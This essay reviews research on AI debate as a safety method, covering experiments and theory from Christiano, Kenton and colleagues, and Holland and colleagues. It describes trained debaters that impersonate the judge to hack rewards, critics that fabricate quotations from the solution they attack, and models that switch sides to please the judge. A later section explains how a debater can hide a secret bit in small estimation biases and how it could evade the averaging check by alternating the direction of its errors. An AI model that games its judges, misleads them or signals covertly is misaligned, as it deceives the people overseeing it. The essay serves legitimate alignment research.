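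In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models under the rules of prover-estimator debate. The prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and debated answers to questions about long passages. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round of training to make its probabilities more accurate. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only after every fifth round, so it received at most twenty updates in a run of 100 rounds. Larger commercial models decided whether the final sub-claims were true.

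Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's measured distance from the original model barely changed, and Guan and Hou write that a prover frozen from the start would probably have behaved much the same. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

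The paper's summary describes agents that converge on degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The reported results don't show this, because the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, its sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn from such training. Their results are equally consistent with the models being too small, the updates too few and the rewards unreliable. They also kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscated arguments, so the theory's main claimed benefit remains untested.

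### An opponent that learns alongside the debater

In a much larger experiment at Google DeepMind, the debaters clearly learned. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One network played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A smaller model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob.

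Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. She did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, Alice didn't develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training used the known correct answers. The difference between the first two figures is small, and it is less certain than the statistical comparison suggests, because the comparison treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob and declined without him, because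 most questions for which people would want debate have no answer key to show when to stop training.

This is good evidence for one part of Christiano's argument. An opponent rewarded for objecting lowered the reward for passing off a wrong answer as right. The evidence doesn't cover narrowing a dispute, because Bob criticised the whole solution and the judge ruled on the final answer.

Consistent with the first half of the prediction, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of his objections identified skipped steps or unjustified claims. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts. In one version of the setup, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training taught him to object regardless because he gained whenever the judge rejected Alice.

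Bob's habit of challenging didn't fade in this experiment, but the experiment is a weak test of the 2018 warning. Even at Alice's peak, about a quarter of her answers were wrong, so Bob still had plenty of real errors to find. The rules also rewarded him for successful objections to correct answers, so he would have had a reason to keep objecting even if Alice had always been right.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each player with versions of the other from 5% earlier or later in the run, and saw no clear cycling. Bob improved until roughly 25% of the way through training and Alice until about 40%, after which their results against each other were fairly stable. This comparison could miss slow cycles because the versions were so close together in training, but Alice's steady accuracy is also evidence against large cycles.

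### A challenge that is itself dishonest

Christiano expected that debaters would have to be honest to defend what they said, but training sometimes made the opponent less honest. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but risked leaving too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

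The behaviour was worse with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fifty words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him.

Giving Alice a rebuttal made the weak judge's verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to what she had achieved with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal did not help. But Alice filled her rebuttals with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, so the extra round improved the answers without making the debate about them more honest. That may be acceptable if users see only the answers, but Christiano's argument is about the justifications.

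Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers and tracked whether she kept obeying during training. At first she obeyed, and occasionally gave herself away by mentioning the instruction. After about a fifth of the training she was largely ignoring it, and her accuracy later peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. This happened without Bob too, so the judge's verdicts alone were enough to discourage deliberately wrong answers. Afterwards, Bob kept Alice from fooling the judge.

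When Bob also had instructions to mislead a weakened judge, he kept fabricating errors until the end of training. His difference from Alice makes sense given the rewards, because she could win more easily by solving the problem, while he had to argue against a solution that was usually right. Dishonesty that comes from an instruction is also mild, since a model can learn to ignore the instruction. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that wrong answers trained into small models faded more slowly when debates had more rounds.

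### Finding the flaw and getting credit for it

Bob may have quibbled because he couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. To test this, Kenton and colleagues trained him separately on fixed solutions from Alice, using the known answers. He learned to classify the solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

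An opponent that can find a flaw may still be slow to learn to point it out, because its reward depends on how the judge responds. Debaters may also learn tricks that are easier to pick up than honest challenges. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the debaters' skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than their skill at solving them. The researchers' explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

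A liar can reuse one trick in thousands of debates, while a sound challenge has to fit the particular error. This seems bad for honesty, but an opponent may need only one reply to a common trick. Alice's impersonations disappeared in the runs with Bob, and an opponent can point out that kind of manipulation without understanding the mathematics.

### Whether the opponent has to keep learning

In Christiano's account, the debater becomes honest because the opponent improves. An opponent that was good enough from the start might work just as well. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used critics that never changed, and the debater did no better than it did without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the debater.

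The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in 2026 with a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring solutions imitates training Alice, and picking the critiques that lower the score most imitates training Bob. The main experiment covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

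On the programming questions, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding an ordinary, unselected critique lowered her win rate and raised her accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Picking the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference in any of the three areas.

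If training worked the same way, Alice would become more accurate even against an opponent that never improved. But Sonnet 4.6 could already write useful critiques, so this opponent had less to learn than the one in Christiano's account. The sample was also too small to detect a modest benefit from better critiques. Finally, selection can't produce a challenge that the model would almost never write.

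The two groups may disagree because they put different amounts of optimization pressure on Alice. Selecting the best of ten or twenty solutions gives her little opportunity to find errors that a fixed critic overlooks. Over thousands of training updates, she could learn to make exactly those errors, and only an opponent that was also still learning would have a chance of catching them.

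## Whether surviving a challenge means being honest

If training works, the only justifications left are ones that survive a skilled opponent. Christiano concluded that debaters then have to be honest. That conclusion depends on how reliably the justifications that survive are honest ones, because the game rewards survival and never tests honesty directly.

Four properties of a justification are easy to run together:

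- True: its sub-claims and inferences are correct.
- Sincerely believed: the debater thinks they are correct.
- Defensible at depth T: it survives the best challenge when T rounds remain.
- Not misleading: the debater doesn't use it to give the judge a belief that the debater thinks is false.

An honest justification has the second and fourth properties. It can still be false, because honest debaters make mistakes.

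| What the debater does | True | Believed | Defensible | Not misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right sum of four numbers at depth 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds them up wrongly without noticing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Knowingly relies on a misconception that the judge shares | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rightly senses that a scan shows a tumour but can't explain why | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
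| Proves that a bridge is unsafe with true evidence, chosen to make the judge blame a repair crew it thinks is innocent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the ideal game, the claims that are true, the claims debaters believe and the claims they can defend are the same, because only true claims survive enough rounds and the induction assumes that debaters know which claims are true. The argument about the bridge would survive even in this game, because every step in it is true.

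### Two conflicting answers that both survive

Irving and colleagues noted that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Neither debater can refute the other's answer. A debate that is too short creates the same problem for questions that do have checkable answers, as with the judge left choosing between 19 and 20.

Two conflicting answers can both be defensible at the depth a debate allows. In the July 2020 thread, Christiano called what a judge can infer in that case "basically the open research question." His working answer was that the judge should more or less ignore both, which is a much stricter test than surviving a challenge. In a dispute about sums, this test rules out every false sum that the debate is too short to expose, because the true sum is always at least as defensible.

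The test works only if someone mentions the rival or the judge thinks of it. An opponent facing a lie has good reason to mention it, but so does a liar facing the truth. With too few rounds left, a liar can answer a true "19" with "20", leaving the judge with only their prior belief. The judge can avoid being misled by ignoring both statements, but then learns nothing from them.

Christiano's test also lets conflicts stand if they make no difference to the answer. At depth 1, one debater might support a total of 36 by claiming that the halves sum to 17 and 19, while the other claims 18 and 18. The debate is too short to settle which is right, but the judge doesn't need to know, since both pairs add up to 36. The answer is correct, but a false justification has survived. This is harmless if the user wants only the total, but not if they later rely on the sums of the halves.

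### True answers that no argument can establish

Demski's example of Plato's lunch in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* shows that an answer can be true without having the other properties. It may be true that Plato ate fish, but a debater who says so is only guessing, so Shah seems right that the honest answer is that the question can't be settled.

This is an easy case because the debaters don't know the answer either. Shah mentioned but set aside a harder kind of question, which an AI system can answer but can't justify to people. His example was how the system experiences the colour red. The tumour in the table is a more practical example. Suppose the system is 90% sure that the scan shows a tumour, but everything it can point out would make a doctor only 60% sure. If its reward depends on what it can defend, it does best to say 60%. It could cite its record on earlier scans, but only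 if somebody later found out which of those patients had tumours.

Shah used several definitions of the right answer during the discussion, which is part of the difficulty. One was the answer people would want if they knew everything the system knows, which for the scan is 90%. Another was what people would justifiably believe after reflecting for a long time, which might be closer to 60%. Shah later realised that much of the exchange had relied on a third, under which an answer is honest if the arguments for it eventually have no defeaters.

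Under the third definition, Christiano's last step is almost trivially true, because "honest" then means little more than "defensible in the end". Shah agreed that this definition doesn't correspond to reality. Demski was willing to use it for honesty but not for correctness.

### Whether debaters argue for what they believe

Shah would have preferred to define honesty as accurately reporting the system's beliefs, but saw no easy way to define them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used a rough measure, counting an answer as a model's belief if the model gave it most often in five attempts and still gave it when they reworded the question. By this measure, all four models had beliefs on 145 of 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion.

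The researchers then told a model that the judge was likely to disagree with it and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would presumably like, but rarely switched when the judge wasn't described. None of them had been trained to debate, so debate training may start from models that already argue for whichever side they expect to please the judge.

In the debates, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer in about 85% of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were debating. Its own opinions probably decided many verdicts. If the debaters mostly shared those opinions, that alone would have made them win more often when sincere.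 When GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

Trainers could try to reward sincerity directly, for instance by checking a model's internals for signs that it is planning to mislead. Demski pointed out that the second debater often has to lie in the usual zero-sum debate, so penalising lies might stop training from making progress. The penalty would work better if the second debater could concede instead.

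### Arguments that mislead without a false step

Demski called an argument "dishonest" if it looks valid on first reading but manipulates the reader. In one example, a person choosing a travelling salesman's route approves any route that the AI system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distance. If the system states the distance correctly and the route really is peaceful, an opponent has no false sub-claim to challenge. It has to challenge the inference instead, by explaining that a peaceful route isn't necessarily short and that a shorter one exists.

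Demski assumed that an explanation like this always exists. This extends Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome is terrible by people's own values, there is always some way to explain to them why. In Demski's version, every bad argument has a defeater, and every bad defeater has one too. The second part is necessary because a system trained only to raise objections could talk people out of almost anything.

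The reasoning is that it's hard to see what would make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain its flaw. Demski found this plausible but not clearly true. It seems fairly convincing if the explanation can be any length and the listener has unlimited patience. But for a challenge to succeed, the opponent has to find an explanation that this particular judge can follow in the remaining rounds, which is a much stronger requirement. A commenter on *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute, raised the possibility of flaws so subtle that people can't recognise them even after the best possible explanation.

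If the assumption holds, Demski thought that some form of debate could prevent manipulation even if most hard questions have no tree of sub-claims that people can check. If it fails, some manipulative arguments would survive however skilled the opponent and however long the debate, and training would favour them because they win. Even if the assumption holds, debate also needs some good arguments to have no convincing defeater, as Shah pointed out when discussing scoring rules.

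### Winning with something other than the answer

A debater can also be honest without answering the question. In an example from *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, the question is what 2 + 2 equals. Alice says 4. Bob describes a practical way to make human extinction less likely, and argues that rewarding this kind of information would do more good than rewarding arithmetic. Everything Bob says may be true, sincere and defensible, and a judge who cares only about consequences may pick him.

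One reader replied that the judge could use Bob's information and still mark 4 as the correct answer. That solves the problem if the judge follows the instructions, though a very persuasive debater might convince the judge not to. Yes-or-no questions mostly avoid the problem, because Bob can't carry out his plan on them.

A debater that answers the question can still choose which arguments to use. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, published in September 2026, Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied how a debater can use this choice for another purpose. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the debater can prove that it is with evidence that points to neglected maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

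The opponent has little reason to object, because exposing the slant wouldn't change the verdict. It can have more reason to object to omissions that make the answer itself worse. *Unexploitable search* gives the example of an AI adviser that makes sound suggestions about experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter replied that a judge who could recognise this omission would prefer advice that filled the gap, so an opponent would gain by pointing it out.

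### A signal inside the margin of error

Holland and colleagues give each debater a task objective, Φ, which is to win, and a latent objective, Ψ, which is some other effect of the debate. The debater maximises Φ + λΨ, where λ is the weight on Ψ, but considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above a chosen level. In their main results, Ψ is how much information the transcript reveals about Q, a hidden yes-or-no fact unrelated to the verdict.

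They apply this to the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states the probability that each step's result is 1 and Bob can dispute that probability. A random draw then fixes the result. Because everyone estimates from random samples, the rules have to tolerate small errors. Alice exploits this tolerance by adding a small amount Δ to every estimate if Q is true and subtracting Δ if Q is false.

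How much she can add depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in each step. If shifting every step by one percentage point shifts the answer by at most one point, a bias of less than 1/2,400 changes her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. With a bias well above 1/300, an honest Bob nearly always catches her, and she wins at most about 1% of the time. The theorems establish little about biases between these two ranges.

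The information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of the initial uncertainty about Q. Doubling the bias reveals about four times as much, and running ten times as many rounds reveals about ten times as much. For example, suppose every step would be a fair coin toss if Alice were honest, her bias is 1/2,400, and an observer guesses Q by checking whether more than half the results are 1.

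| Rounds | Chance of guessing Q correctly |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50.3% |
| 10,000 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.6% |

A round here is one small step of a written computation, so a million rounds is less unrealistic than it sounds. A debate with only a few rounds would reveal almost nothing this way. But a debater writing ordinary sentences has far more freedom in each one than a shift of 0.04 percentage points allows.

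A challenge can even complete the disclosure, because it shows the judge the exact number that Alice reported. If she bases her estimates on ten samples, an honest report is a multiple of 0.1. If she shifts an honest estimate of 0.4 by a bias of 0.03, the judge can tell from a report of 0.43 that she added the bias, or from 0.37 that she subtracted it.

### Checking for a persistent bias

The proposed remedy lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over the last W rounds, as well as any single report. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves a constant bias unchanged, so the smallest bias that the check is sure to catch shrinks as 1/√W. In the example, a window of 256 rounds catches a bias of 1/2,400. An honest Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice with a detectable constant bias wins less than 1% of the time.

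Catching a bias half that size takes a window four times as long, and the judge has to check every round in it. If every step relied on human judgement, settling one dispute over 256 rounds would take about 11 billion judgements using the constants in the proof, compared with about 20 million for a dispute over a single step.

Alice could also avoid the check by alternating the direction of her errors. If Q is true, she adds Δ in odd rounds and subtracts it in even ones, and if Q is false, she does the reverse. Her average error stays close to zero, but an observer who knows the pattern learns just as much. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied, not that it keeps transcripts free of hidden information.

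### What this means for Christiano's argument

The result mostly shows the limits of Christiano's claim. The threat of a challenge deters lies that an opponent can expose and that would make the debater lose, and the September 2026 paper does not show otherwise. In the model, Alice's small biases hardly affect the verdict.

But the result does count against the stronger claim that debaters end up honest in everything they say. Alice isn't quite sincere, since she reports numbers that differ slightly from her own estimates. She only has to be honest within the margin the judge tolerates, and over many rounds her small departures add up to a message.

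The message may not deceive anyone, because Q is a real fact and the transcript reveals the truth about it. The paper also counts information that the judge has no practical way to decode. The danger is greater if another copy of the model reads the transcript and the two copies use it to coordinate. Holland and colleagues suggest a different measure for cases where the debater wants to distort the judge's beliefs, but don't analyse it.

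A debater can send such a message without saying anything false. Suppose a question has many correct answers, split evenly between the two parts of a long list, and Alice has to name one. If Q is true, she picks from the second part 75% of the time, and otherwise 25% of the time. Bob has nothing to challenge, because every answer she gives is correct. But an observer who sees one answer can guess whether Q is true and be right 75% of the time. After eleven such questions, an observer who goes by the majority of her answers is right about 97% of the time.

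*Unexploitable search* proposes a separate game to make Alice choose more evenly. Bob secretly picks a test for bad outputs before Alice produces hers. If her output fails the test, Bob wins if he can produce a similar one that passes and scores about as well on the original task. Alice therefore risks losing if she favours any one kind of output. With unlimited computing power, she would choose evenly among all the high-scoring outputs. If every bad output has a good one close to it, at least half of her outputs would be good.

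Half is a low standard. A commenter also objected that the game could make a well-behaved Alice worse. If Bob chose a test that labels good outputs as bad, she would have to produce some bad outputs to avoid losing. The reply was that such a test would rarely be Bob's best choice, and that the game could still be useful even if it only stopped Alice from repeatedly serving the same hidden aim across her answers.
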